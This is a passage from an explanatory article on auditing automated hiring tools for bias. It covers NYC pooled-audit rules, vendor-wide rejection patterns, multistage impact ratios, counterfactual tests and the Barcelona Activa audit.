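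If there is not enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which can come from any other source. The auditor must explain where the test data came from and why historical data could not be used. The city has not set a minimum number of applicants, so the auditor decides how much data is enough. In one of the city's examples, an employer with three years of adequate data can use its own data alone or a pooled audit to which it contributes, but it can't use test data.

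The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection also confirms that the employers in a pooled audit do not have to be hiring for the same type of position, so a bank's results for analysts and a warehouse's results for packers can go into the same selection rate. The department's worked example merges applicants from several employers (1,390 men and 1,181 women) into one set of tables that doesn't separate employers or positions.

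Bommasani and colleagues warn that their main recommendation, to measure adverse impact for each position, may contradict this guidance. The conflict is limited because an auditor may add results for each position to the required ones, but an employer can comply without the position-level results.

Requiring employers to contribute data does little to prevent masking. Suppose a pool contains 10,000 Black and 10,000 white applicants, and half of each group passed. A new employer adds 100 applicants from each group, of whom 25 Black and 50 white applicants passed. The employer's own impact ratio is 0.5, but adding its data only lowers the pooled ratio from 1.0 to 0.995, so readers of the published result learn almost nothing about that employer's hiring.

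Pooling is even harder to defend when each customer has a custom model. The rule allows an auditor to use data from other employers that use the same automated employment decision tool, but it does not specify whether two models trained on different workforces are the same tool. An auditor who treats them as one because they share a brand name may give an employer results from models that employer never used.

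### The case for pooling

An employer new to a tool has no results of its own, and evidence from other employers is better than none. Their results are a reasonable first estimate if they used the same model and settings for similar jobs. The new employer should check that estimate once enough of its own applicants have gone through the tool.

Small employers have a more lasting problem, because they may never fill one job often enough to test it alone. Suppose a tool screens 50 Black and 50 white applicants for each of 20 positions, and recommends 19 of the Black applicants and 25 of the white applicants each time. The impact ratio is 0.76 at every position, but the gap at any single position is only about 1.2 standard deviations. Pooling all 20 positions raises it to about 5.4. An auditor who tested each position alone and reported only significant results would miss a consistent disadvantage.

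Pooling works in this example because the pattern is the same in every position. An auditor can only know that by looking at the positions first, so the pooled figure should be reported alongside the separate ones. If the groups tend to apply for different positions, the auditor should compare applicants within each position and then combine those comparisons, as the standard Mantel-Haenszel test does. This avoids the false alarm in the earlier example, where one position was simply harder to get, but gaps in opposite directions can still cancel out.

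The possible objection that hundreds of separate position-level tables would confuse a vendor's customers is weaker, because each employer needs only the results for its own positions. Bommasani told Smith that vendors should measure each model separately and that employers should ask for the figures before they buy. DirectEmployers considers position-level analysis the existing federal standard, and the Uniform Guidelines do call for employers to look at adverse impact job by job.

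### What only vendor-wide data shows

Some effects don't show up in one company's data. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that screened applicants at more than one employer, and 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model. Pymetrics also stored an applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. Someone who applied to two employers with the same model could therefore get the same score twice while believing that each employer had assessed them separately. This was rare in the data because few people applied to both employers in a pair.

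Different models from the same vendor can also tend to reject the same people. To test for this, the researchers compared the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied with the share they would expect if the decisions for each position were independent. They calculated the expected share by multiplying the rejection rates. For example, if four positions each have a 50% rejection rate and the decisions are independent, about 6% of people who apply to all four will be rejected from all of them (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

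The researchers found more of these "systemic rejections" than chance would predict from the actual rejection rates of the positions people applied for, whatever the number of applications. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, and 4% of them, or roughly 20 people, got none.

The excess is real, but its cause is less certain. Some applicants are better suited to most jobs than others, so even employers that share no software will tend to agree about them. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability and acknowledge that this affects their finding. For comparison, they analyzed an experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as chance predicts. But the experimenters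 had designed the applicants to be equally appealing, which removes much of the reason for employers to agree. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of real differences between people.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which Pymetrics scored a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, producing usable results for 939 people. Each of them got a recommendation from at least 52 models. Because real people don't apply everywhere, the researchers also limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that had actually scored them. Under that limit, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

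An impact ratio would not reveal that some people are rejected everywhere they apply, because those people might be spread evenly across races and sexes. No employer sees where else its applicants applied, so only someone with the vendor's records, linked by applicant, can look for the pattern. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not block publication. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

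### Matching the data to the question

An auditor should choose the level of data (position, employer or vendor) that fits the question and draw conclusions only about that level. Most employers and applicants care about whether a tool disadvantages a group applying for a particular job, and the position is the right level for that question.

| Question | Whose data to count |
|---|---|
| Does the tool disadvantage a group applying for this job? | Applicants for that position, at the pass mark the employer uses |
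| Does the employer have a problem across its jobs? | All its positions, first separately and then combined |
| Does one model cause the same problem wherever employers use it? | Every position that uses the model, listed by employer |
| Does the vendor test its models properly before launch? | Test data and records of how the vendor built the models |
| Do the vendor's models keep rejecting the same people? | All the vendor's customers, with each person's applications linked |

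An employer may use one model to hire for several positions, such as cashier and shift manager. The ratios for these positions may differ because different people apply. The auditor should report both positions, but should look at the shared model first if both have the same gap.

### When there are too few applicants

A position with few applicants still belongs in the audit, because leaving it out makes the overall result look more complete than it is. Leaving out small demographic groups has the same effect. New York City lets an auditor exclude a group from the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the auditor must still report the group's numbers and explain the exclusion.

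That exception does not help much in a small audit. Another of the city's examples covers 168 applicants of known race and sex, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women. Four people are more than 2% of the total, so the auditor has to calculate a ratio for them. Two of the four scored above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.67. If one more had, the ratio would have been 1.0. A JD Supra article on the final rule advises caution with ratios from groups this small.

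The auditor can often get more data without combining results that aren't comparable. The best source is usually the same position over a longer period, as long as the model, settings and pass mark have not changed. The next best is other positions at the same employer that use the same model and attract similar applicants, followed by the same model at other employers. The auditor should list what went into each total so that readers can see whether one large position dominates it.

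Tests that don't depend on the number of applicants can help too. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes examining individual decisions alongside the usual comparison of groups. A counterfactual test, such as changing only the name on a resume, works even with a single applicant, but it can miss indirect effects. For example, Pymetrics's games did not use names, and the selection rates still differed by race.

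If the numbers are still too small, the auditor should report the counts and say that they do not settle the question. Suppose a tool recommends 5 of 12 Black applicants and 9 of 18 white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.83, which looks like a pass, but it would have been 0.67 if the tool had recommended 4 of the 12 Black applicants instead of 5.

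## Checking how one stage affects the next

A program that ranks resumes can treat all applicants alike and still advance very few women. Sloane and colleagues give the example of a company that uses one program to find people and invite them to apply, and another to rank their resumes. The company wants to hire more women, so it audits the ranker and corrects the gender bias in how the ranker processes language. If the outreach program discriminates against women, the corrected ranker will still have few women to rank.

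Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women are suitable for the job. After outreach, 1,500 of the men and 500 of the women apply, and the ranker passes 20% of each group:

| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply after outreach | 1,500 of 10,000 (15%) | 500 of 10,000 (5%) | 0.33 |
| Pass the ranker | 300 of 1,500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Both stages together | 300 of 10,000 (3%) | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 0.33 |

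An auditor who examined only the ranker would correctly report a ratio of 1.0, but the company did not give men and women the same chance overall. A suitable man was three times as likely as a suitable woman to get past the ranker.

The number of applicants doesn't prove that the outreach program caused the gap, since the program may have invited as many women as men but fewer women accepted. To find out, the auditor needs lists of the people the program invited and the people it could have invited.

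### How stage ratios combine

The ratios in the table multiply: 0.33 × 1.00 = 0.33. This works for any number of stages. If women pass three stages at rates w₁, w₂ and w₃, the share who pass all three is w₁ × w₂ × w₃, provided each rate counts only people who passed the stage before. The same is true of men, with rates m₁, m₂ and m₃. Dividing one by the other gives the product rule:

end-to-end ratio = (w₁ × w₂ × w₃) ÷ (m₁ × m₂ × m₃) = (w₁ ÷ m₁) × (w₂ ÷ m₂) × (w₃ ÷ m₃)

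Small gaps at each stage can add up to a large gap overall. Suppose 8,000 men and 8,000 women enter a process in which each of three stages passes 50% of men and 45% of women. The number of men falls to 4,000, then 2,000, then 1,000, and the number of women to 3,600, then 1,620, then 729. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.9 at every stage, which is above the four-fifths threshold, but across all three stages it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, which is below the threshold.

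Multiplying the stage impact ratios gives the end-to-end ratio only if the reference group stays the same throughout. An impact ratio is usually a group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group at that stage, so the reference group can change between stages. Suppose screening passes 40% of women and 50% of men, and an interview scorer then passes 50% of the remaining women and 40% of the remaining men. The impact ratio is 0.8 for women at screening and 0.8 for men at the interview. Multiplying the two gives 0.64, but 20% of each sex passes both stages, so the true end-to-end ratio is 1.0. With men as the reference group at both stages, the ratios for women are 0.8 and 1.25, and their product is 1.0.

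To combine results from separate audits, an auditor should therefore ask for the counts behind the ratios. The counts also show whether anyone joined partway through. If a recruiter sends some people straight to the interview, not everyone interviewed has passed screening, and the rule doesn't apply.

*The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov et al., 2019) proves that if two groups pass every stage at equal rates, their final rates will also be equal. Equal final rates don't guarantee equal rates at every stage, because a later stage can offset an earlier one, as the promotions did in *Connecticut v. Teal*.

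Emelianov and colleagues also ran two-stage selections on three standard datasets, using an algorithm designed to choose as many good candidates as possible. When they required equality only in the final result, the intermediate stage was sometimes highly unequal. In some cases, the share of good candidates among those selected was 1.6 times as high when only the final result had to be equal as when both stages did. But they found that a selection could usually come close to equality at each stage without losing much accuracy. They assumed that the decision-maker knows exactly how likely each candidate is to be good, so an employer's results could differ.

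### How an earlier stage can distort a later result

An earlier stage can also make a neutral tool look biased by changing the mix of people who reach it. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 500 of each are strong candidates. Screening is harder on women, but the interview scorer that follows passes 80% of strong candidates and 20% of weaker ones, whatever their sex:

| | Men | Women |
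|---|---|---|
| Apply | 500 strong, 500 weaker | 500 strong, 500 weaker |
| Pass screening | 500 strong, 300 weaker | 400 strong, 100 weaker |
| Pass the interview scorer | 400 strong, 60 weaker | 320 strong, 20 weaker |
| Pass rate at the interview | 460 of 800 (57.5%) | 340 of 500 (68%) |
| Pass rate for the whole process | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) |

The interview scorer treats equally strong men and women alike. Women pass it at a higher rate only because screening removed most of the weaker women but let through most of the weaker men. Over the whole process, 34% of women and 46% of men pass, a ratio of about 0.74. An employer that looked only at the interview pass rates might conclude that the scorer favors women. Making the scorer harder on women would then widen the overall gap.

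This selection effect can also hide bias. Suppose the scorer still passed 80% of strong men and 20% of weaker men, but only 68% of strong women and 16% of weaker women. It would pass 288 of the 500 women, or 57.6%, which is almost the same as the men's rate. The interview's impact ratio would be close to 1.0, even though a strong woman would be less likely to pass than a strong man.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for the effect. In this model, a biased screen adds an amount *b* to the scores of one group and subtracts *b* from the scores of the other, so a disfavored applicant needs an unbiased score 2*b* higher to pass. The disfavored applicants who just pass are better than the favored ones who just pass, but usually by less than 2*b*, because part of any high score is luck. If the two groups are equally good on average, the difference in true quality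 at the pass mark is:

gap = 2*b* × λ

Here λ is the reliability of the scores, the share of variation in unbiased scores that reflects real differences between people. If λ is 0.5, the gap in quality is half the extra score that the disfavored group needed. In one of Arbuzov's calculations, the median applicant had a 5% chance of success and the screen admitted the top 10%. Disfavored applicants who got in averaged about a 34% chance of success, compared with 18% for favored applicants who got in.

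An auditor can apply this reasoning in reverse, using Becker's outcome test. If the women who pass screening later outperform the men who pass, screening may have been harder on women. Arbuzov warns that this gap alone doesn't prove bias, since the women who applied may have been better on average. The model also has little direct support, because Arbuzov compared its figures with real measurements only for academic peer review.

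Comparing people who were alike when they reached the tool is safer. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) does this for prosecutors, who decide whether to charge people after arrests that may themselves have been discriminatory. It proposes measuring how much the charging decision would change, on average, if the prosecutor perceived the same arrested people as white instead of Black. For the neutral interview scorer, the equivalent measure would be zero despite the unequal pass rates. But real data don't label candidates "strong" or "weaker", so an auditor can make this comparison only by assuming that the records contain enough information to identify similar candidates. The result also does not apply to people who never reached the second stage.

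### When fair tools make an unfair process

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows theoretically that tools that are each fair by a strict definition can produce an unfair result together. The paper uses a standard called individual fairness, which requires a tool to treat similar people similarly. Two people's difference is scored from 0 to 1 on a measure chosen for the task, and their chances of passing may not differ by more than that score.

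Suppose two applicants differ by 0.1. A screening tool and an interview scorer each give the first applicant a 90% chance of passing and the second an 80% chance, so each tool just meets the standard. The first applicant's chance of passing both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the second's is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The difference is 0.17, so the combined process does not meet the standard.

Dwork and Ilvento proved that such tools can exist whenever two people differ at both stages and the standard for the final result is at least as strict as the standards for the stages. But not every pair of fair tools has this problem. If one person had a 40% chance at each stage and another had a 30% chance, their combined chances would be 16% and 9%, and the difference of 0.07 would meet the standard. Dwork and Ilvento also showed that tools that look unfair separately can sometimes form a fair system. They concluded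 that testing parts separately, without understanding the whole system, cannot safely show whether the system is fair.

One of their examples involves outreach. A job advertiser bids fairly for the only advertising space on a website, but a seller of household goods values women's attention more highly and outbids the job advertiser, so fewer qualified women see the job. If the job advertiser bids more for women, equal numbers of men and women may see the job, but most of the extra views could come from women without children, because the seller still outbids the job advertiser for new mothers. An auditor who compared only men and women would miss this.

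Stages can also define merit differently. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) considers only qualified people's chances and proves that, under certain conditions, a group's advantages or disadvantages at each stage multiply, as in the product rule. In its example, 90 people from a majority group and 10 from a minority apply to a company that interviews 20 applicants and hires two. If the company gives minority applicants three times the majority's chance of an interview and then hires without regard to group, it can expect to hire 1.5 majority and 0.5 minority applicants. It would get the same result by choosing interviewees without regard to group and then giving minority interviewees three times the majority's chance of being hired.

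The proof requires the first stage to be fair to people who are qualified for the job, but a resume screen may be fair only to people with good resumes. Suppose 100 men and 100 women can all do the job well, but only 60 of the women have a good resume, compared with 90 of the men, because fewer women received advice on writing one. The screen passes every good resume, and the interview scorer passes 80% of the people it sees. Both tools treat men and women equally by their own standards, but 72 men and 48 women get through, a ratio of women to men of 0.67. A later stage can't always correct this. Bower and colleagues point out that if only one or two members of a minority get interviews, hiring all of them may still leave the result unfair.

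Another difficulty arises when one stage chooses a group of people and the next scores each person relative to that group. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies such processes. Suppose software sorts applicants into interview batches, and a scorer passes only the best person in each batch. If the software usually puts women in batches with an exceptional man, few women will pass, even if they are as qualified as men who pass in other batches. The scorer ranks every batch correctly, so comparing applicants within each batch would not reveal the problem.

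Dwork and colleagues proved that the resulting unfairness can be arbitrarily large, even with only two stages. They preferred designing the first stage to work fairly with a stated range of later stages over treating the whole process as a single unit. The single-unit approach would catch much of the unfairness, but it would not show designers how to build each part, and it would make later stages hard to change. Their preference supports auditing a tool separately, as long as the auditor states which neighboring tools and settings they assumed.

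The same problem can arise with software from different vendors. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue that a parser, a ranker and a cut-off may each look unbiased but discriminate when combined. For example, the parser's vendor may define fairness as ignoring sex, while the ranker's vendor tries to equalize selection rates. Their argument is based on a review of research and regulation, not tests of real products.

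These results show what can go wrong but not how often. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) used real hiring records to examine whether shortlisting equal numbers of men and women leads employers to hire more women. They found that it depends on how closely the screening software and the hiring manager agree.

Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply, the two groups are equally good on average, and the software shortlists the ten best of each for five jobs. If the manager judges people exactly as the software does, the manager will hire the five best applicants overall. They would also have made an ordinary shortlist, so with either shortlist an average of 1.5 of those hired will be women. If the manager's judgments are unrelated to the software's, the shortlisted men and women have equal chances, and an average of 2.5 of those hired will be women.

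Parasurama and Ipeirotis checked this prediction with simulations based on nearly 800,000 applicants for more than 3,600 jobs at eight technology firms. Equal shortlists did not consistently increase the share of women hired and sometimes had almost no effect. The effect varied by type of job, mainly because the software and the managers agreed more for some types than for others. Because the simulations used real applications, they are better evidence of dependence between stages than the theorems alone, though they were not a live trial. An auditor who finds a balanced shortlist shouldn't assume the balance will last through the next stage.

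### Ways to test for dependence

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, recommends that auditors ask which stage a disparity enters at. An auditor of one tool can investigate this by recording which candidates reached the tool, changing the information it receives, or letting some candidates skip the stage before it.

#### Recording who reached the tool

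The auditor needs to know how many people from each group entered and left every earlier stage, starting with the people outreach could have contacted. Knowing what the earlier tools decided about each application also helps. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend logging vendor updates and any manual changes.

Checking how one stage affects the next takes the least work of any check if the employer sets up the records in advance, but without those records it may be impossible later. *Applied and Filtered* describes a seven-stage process at Barcelona Activa, the public employment agency it audited. An analyst there chose keywords for each vacancy and later reviewed the people the search found. The agency documented neither step, so the auditor could not check whether the keywords or the review had excluded people unfairly.

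The employer may not hold all the necessary records either. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that job platforms can control applicant data with no obligation to share it, and that vendors may not keep old versions of their models. An employer can reduce this problem by making access to the data a contract requirement.

#### Changing the earlier output

The auditor can run the same application through a tool twice, changing only what an earlier tool supplied. In the hotel chain's suite, for example, the tool that writes candidate summaries receives the ranking score. The auditor could give it the same resume and chat answers with a score of 61 and then 95. If the second summary is more favorable, the ranker's errors can influence the hiring manager twice, through the score and the wording of the summary.

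If a tool compares applicants with each other, the auditor should also test the same application in several different groups of applicants. Sharma and Molamohammadi advise testing components both separately and together, which helps to distinguish a fault in one tool from a fault in the connection between two tools.

The auditor needs a way to enter chosen inputs, such as a test account or help from the vendor's staff. Running 1,000 applications twice is usually little work for software, but someone must also compare the summaries. The test affects no real applicant if the auditor runs it on copies. It shows only how the tool reacts to a change, so the auditor still needs the employer's records to find out how often such changes occur.

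#### Letting a random sample through

Neither of the other checks shows how rejected applicants would have done at the next stage. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) explains that a later stage collects information only about people whom the earlier stage selected. For example, there are no interview answers from applicants whom the software rejected at screening.

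An employer can get this information by choosing some applicants at random and sending them to the interview regardless of their screening result. The auditor then calculates pass rates for this sample alone. In the example with strong and weaker candidates, the interview scorer would pass about 50% of the men and 50% of the women in the sample. The apparent advantage for women would disappear, and the auditor would know that it came from screening. To check an outreach program in the same way, the employer can invite a random sample of suitable people from the database the program searches.

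The sample may need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 percentage points when about half of the applicants pass, the employer would need about 390 men and 390 women. In the example, screening would have rejected about 270 of these 780 people. Interviewing them by automated chat would cost little, but half-hour interviews with a recruiter would take about 135 hours. An employer with fewer applicants could build up the sample over several months if the tools and settings stayed the same.

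This check requires the employer's cooperation, because an outside auditor can't decide who gets an interview. It gives some applicants an interview they would not otherwise have had. But if the number of interviews is fixed, it takes places from applicants who passed screening, so the employer should add interviews for the sample where it can.

### Counterfactual tests of individual decisions

The tools used before and after the one being audited can also affect tests that examine one decision at a time. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, published in August 2026, proposes scoring each applicant twice. The second time, the auditor replaces protected characteristics, and features that closely indicate them, with those of the advantaged group. If the decision changes, the auditor flags it for human review.

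The author tested the method on two datasets, neither of which was about hiring. One contained US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for a decision to advance an applicant. The other came from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The author trained a simple scoring model on each. On the census data, changing people's protected characteristics changed 8.0% of decisions, and rejections that became passes made up 0.9% of all decisions. Reviewing the 5% of decisions whose scores changed most found 55% of these wrongly rejected people, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership.

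The method needs only two runs per decision and no access to the inside of the model. But the comparison with group membership is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study defines a biased decision as one that changes in the second run, so the test partly predicts its own result. An auditor who has run the model twice already knows which decisions changed.

Its explanations can also be incomplete. In one example, an applicant's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 in the second run. The explanation attributed 21.5 points of the original disadvantage to sex, age and race, which leaves more than 16 points of the increase unexplained. The explanations come from a simplified copy of the model, while the flags come from the model itself.

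Correcting every flagged decision in the census data raised the ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. The author attributes the remaining gap to features that the method treats as merit, such as education and weekly working hours, which also differ between men and women. In a chain of hiring tools, if the method treated a biased score from an earlier tool as merit, it would replace the applicant's sex but leave the earlier bias in place. The method also can't flag an applicant who never reached the tool. The study tested one model at a time, so it provides no evidence about how the method performs across several stages.

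To test a chain, an auditor has to change the original application and run it through every tool again. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) did this with two linked models in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. The first, a language model, extracted information such as skills and education from each resume, and the second ranked the results by similarity to the job description. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, but they presented the test as a worked example rather than an audit of a product in use.

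The audit used language models to create 100 base resumes without personal details for each of five jobs, some suitable for the job and some not. It then made nine versions of each, combining signals such as sex, age, disability, distance from work and a North African name. Of 90 checks, 86 passed, none failed and four needed investigation. In one of the four, resumes that presented the applicant as an older woman with a disability moved by an average of 5.3 places in a list of 100, just over the limit of five. The other three concerned the quality of the ranking. One of these involved the base resumes, so added personal details could not explain it.

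The test may miss some kinds of bias because the researchers ranked each version only against other resumes of the same version. If the ranker had deducted ten points from every older woman with a disability, their order would have stayed the same and the same people would have made the shortlist. A large deduction is unlikely here, because the researchers also compared the scores directly and found that they hardly changed. An auditor checking a real employer's system could avoid the problem by replacing one resume at a time in the original pool with another version, running both programs again, and checking whether that applicant still makes the shortlist.

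## When to examine the whole hiring process

The tests described so far mainly cover software. But recruiters also decide what to search for, which scores to trust and whom to interview. An end-to-end audit follows candidates through the whole hiring process and includes those decisions.

### The case against auditing single moments

Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, base their objection on an older kind of audit. For decades, social scientists have tested employers and landlords for discrimination by sending them applicants who are alike except for a trait such as race. In hiring, researchers now usually send fictitious resumes and count the invitations to interview, known as callbacks. Vecchione and colleagues call this a "thin slice" view because it covers one moment in a longer process. They cite an analysis of more than 100 such studies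 of racial discrimination in employment, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer.

Quillian, Lee and Oliver combined 12 studies that did go that far, covering more than 8,300 applications. Applicants from the majority group received 52% more callbacks than comparable minority applicants, but 128% more job offers. Dividing one figure by the other gives the gap that arose after the callback:

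2.28 ÷ 1.52 = 1.5

Among people who got a callback, majority applicants were about 1.5 times as likely to get an offer. A researcher who stopped at the callback would have missed roughly half the discrimination. The amount of discrimination after the interview was uncorrelated with the amount before it, so an auditor can't use a good result at one stage to predict the result at the next.

Those experiments tested employers, but Vecchione and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to hiring software. A hiring manager who receives a "fair" list of screened applicants may choose from it unfairly, which moves the bias to a stage that no one has examined. Vecchione and colleagues also want auditors to test products as people use them. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition software, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. The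 ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, and Amazon objected that it had ignored the company's advice to use 99% for public safety work. Similarly, if employers leave a resume ranker at its default pass mark, an audit at the vendor's recommended mark could miss bias that affects their applicants.

Vecchione and colleagues accept good reasons for studying a single moment in hiring. Researchers can control a fictitious resume closely and send out thousands. Reading one more resume also takes an employer little effort, whereas interviewing a tester may take a place from a real candidate.

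The claim that audits of resume screening alone "necessarily underestimate" discrimination is true if we count every unfair decision, because examining another stage can only add to the count. But a later stage can offset a disparity from an earlier one, as in *Connecticut v. Teal*, so an auditor who examines only one stage may overstate or understate the gap in final outcomes between groups.

### The Barcelona Activa audit

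*Applied and Filtered*, the August 2026 audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, attempts to show what narrow audits miss. Its author, Gemma Galdón-Clavell, works for Eticas, which sells audits and could profit if employers followed the paper's recommendation of broader audits and continuous monitoring. The work was part of an EU-funded research project.

The agency, Barcelona Activa, matches registered jobseekers with employers in seven stages:

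1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, another company's recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and decides whom to hire.

The audit covered about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry paired one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person could appear many times. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 0.93 times men's, above the four-fifths threshold.

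The shortlisting rates looked much less even once the audit separated different kinds of jobs:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

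The two ratios below 0.8 are very unlikely to be due to chance. Some sectors also had large gaps. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted.

#### What the audit supports

According to *Applied and Filtered*, an auditor who looked only at the model's output would have compared registered with hired candidates and found nothing wrong. But that comparison covers the whole process, including the choices of analysts and employers, and an auditor of TalentClue alone would not normally know whom the employers hired. The worrying ratios came from a single stage, shortlisting, broken down by type of job, so an auditor who examined only that stage could have found them.

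The audit is therefore good evidence against relying on process totals and pooling unlike positions, but much weaker evidence against measuring one stage at a time. According to the paper, the system would also have passed a New York City bias audit. That could be right, because the city lets auditors combine all types of jobs, but its rules call for rates at the stage where the employer uses the tool, not a comparison of registered and hired candidates.

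The paper reports the sex of the people hired, but this reassuring total is the less reliable figure because, according to the paper, the agency does not systematically collect outcomes after shortlisting.

Looking at the whole process revealed things that an audit of shortlisting alone would have missed. The audit compared the candidates with Barcelona's labor force and found no candidates aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the labor force. Older people may never have registered, searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data. The finding therefore doesn't establish discrimination, but the agency has good reason to find out what happened.

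The audit also found that TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but no one recorded whether they did. Before shortlisting began, women's profiles matched vacancies with minimum salaries that were on average €1,147 lower than those matched to men's. Women had the lower average in 15 of 20 sectors, so their choice of sector doesn't fully explain the gap. If women are considered mainly for worse-paid jobs, equal shortlisting rates within each job won't correct that.

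These findings support mapping the whole process and then measuring each stage separately.

#### Who or what caused the gaps

The audit could not separate TalentClue's effect from the analysts' choices. TalentClue's owner did not disclose how the platform matches or ranks people, and the agency had no record of the analysts' choices. The mix of candidates could also have contributed. The audit had no data on skills or work experience, so it could not compare similarly qualified men and women, and 24% of the records omitted the candidate's gender.

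The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also narrowed, from about 6.5 percentage points in men's favor in 2017 to about 1.3 points in 2022. Rates for both groups roughly halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%. That alone would have reduced the gap to a little over three points, so women's position relative to men's seems to have improved too, though the audit could not establish why. The five-year ratios in the table are averages and may not describe the agency's shortlists at the end of the period.

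### How people use a tool's output

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision, so an auditor needs to know how much that person changes the outcome. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 paper by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, reports an experiment that tested whether people correct biased recommendations. The analysis covered 528 participants recruited online.

In each trial, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five resumes and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants first chose without help, and then with recommendations that the researchers had written to imitate AI systems with different amounts of racial bias.

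Participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so a valid answer always contained two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often white candidates were the majority of those chosen for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager. The participants' figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Recommendations | Share favoring white candidates | Participants' choices favoring white candidates |
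|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias toward non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderate bias almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Even those who called the recommendations poor were influenced by them in some conditions.

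When the system recommended only white candidates, about 95% of white candidates and 55% of equally qualified non-white candidates got an interview, an impact ratio of about 0.58. Without recommendations, about 75% of each group got one. The 90% figure is not the share of chosen candidates who were white.

Participants probably relied on the system's advice more than people would in many real hiring decisions. The qualified candidates were so alike that participants had little reason to reject the advice, and the four-minute limit gave them little time to look for one. No one's job depended on the result. The researchers also discarded 345 of 2,300 trials because participants chose the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in some of the recommendations. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that human review doesn't automatically remove bias.

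#### Evidence from professionals

Professionals relied on the software less in an experiment run in Italy and Germany in 2023. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking to choose between two applicants at a time. The applicants were real people who had already done a task, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed. Some professionals had no AI advice, while others had advice from either a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favored men and Germans.

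The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, even though the researchers had told them which they were using. They often ignored both. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

The advice still changed the overall result. Without AI, the professionals tended to favor women. With the fair model, that tendency disappeared, and with the generic model they favored men. Even if people often disagree with a tool, an auditor shouldn't conclude that it has no effect, because small pushes in the same direction can add up over many decisions.

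Recruiters can also improve on a tool. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about vacancies. A recommendation program first shows them 100 candidates for each job. They can check this list or skip it, and then search the database themselves. The researchers analyzed 58,765 jobs over 27 months and compared women's chances of selection with men's:

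| How candidates were selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Program's top candidates, with no human choice | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
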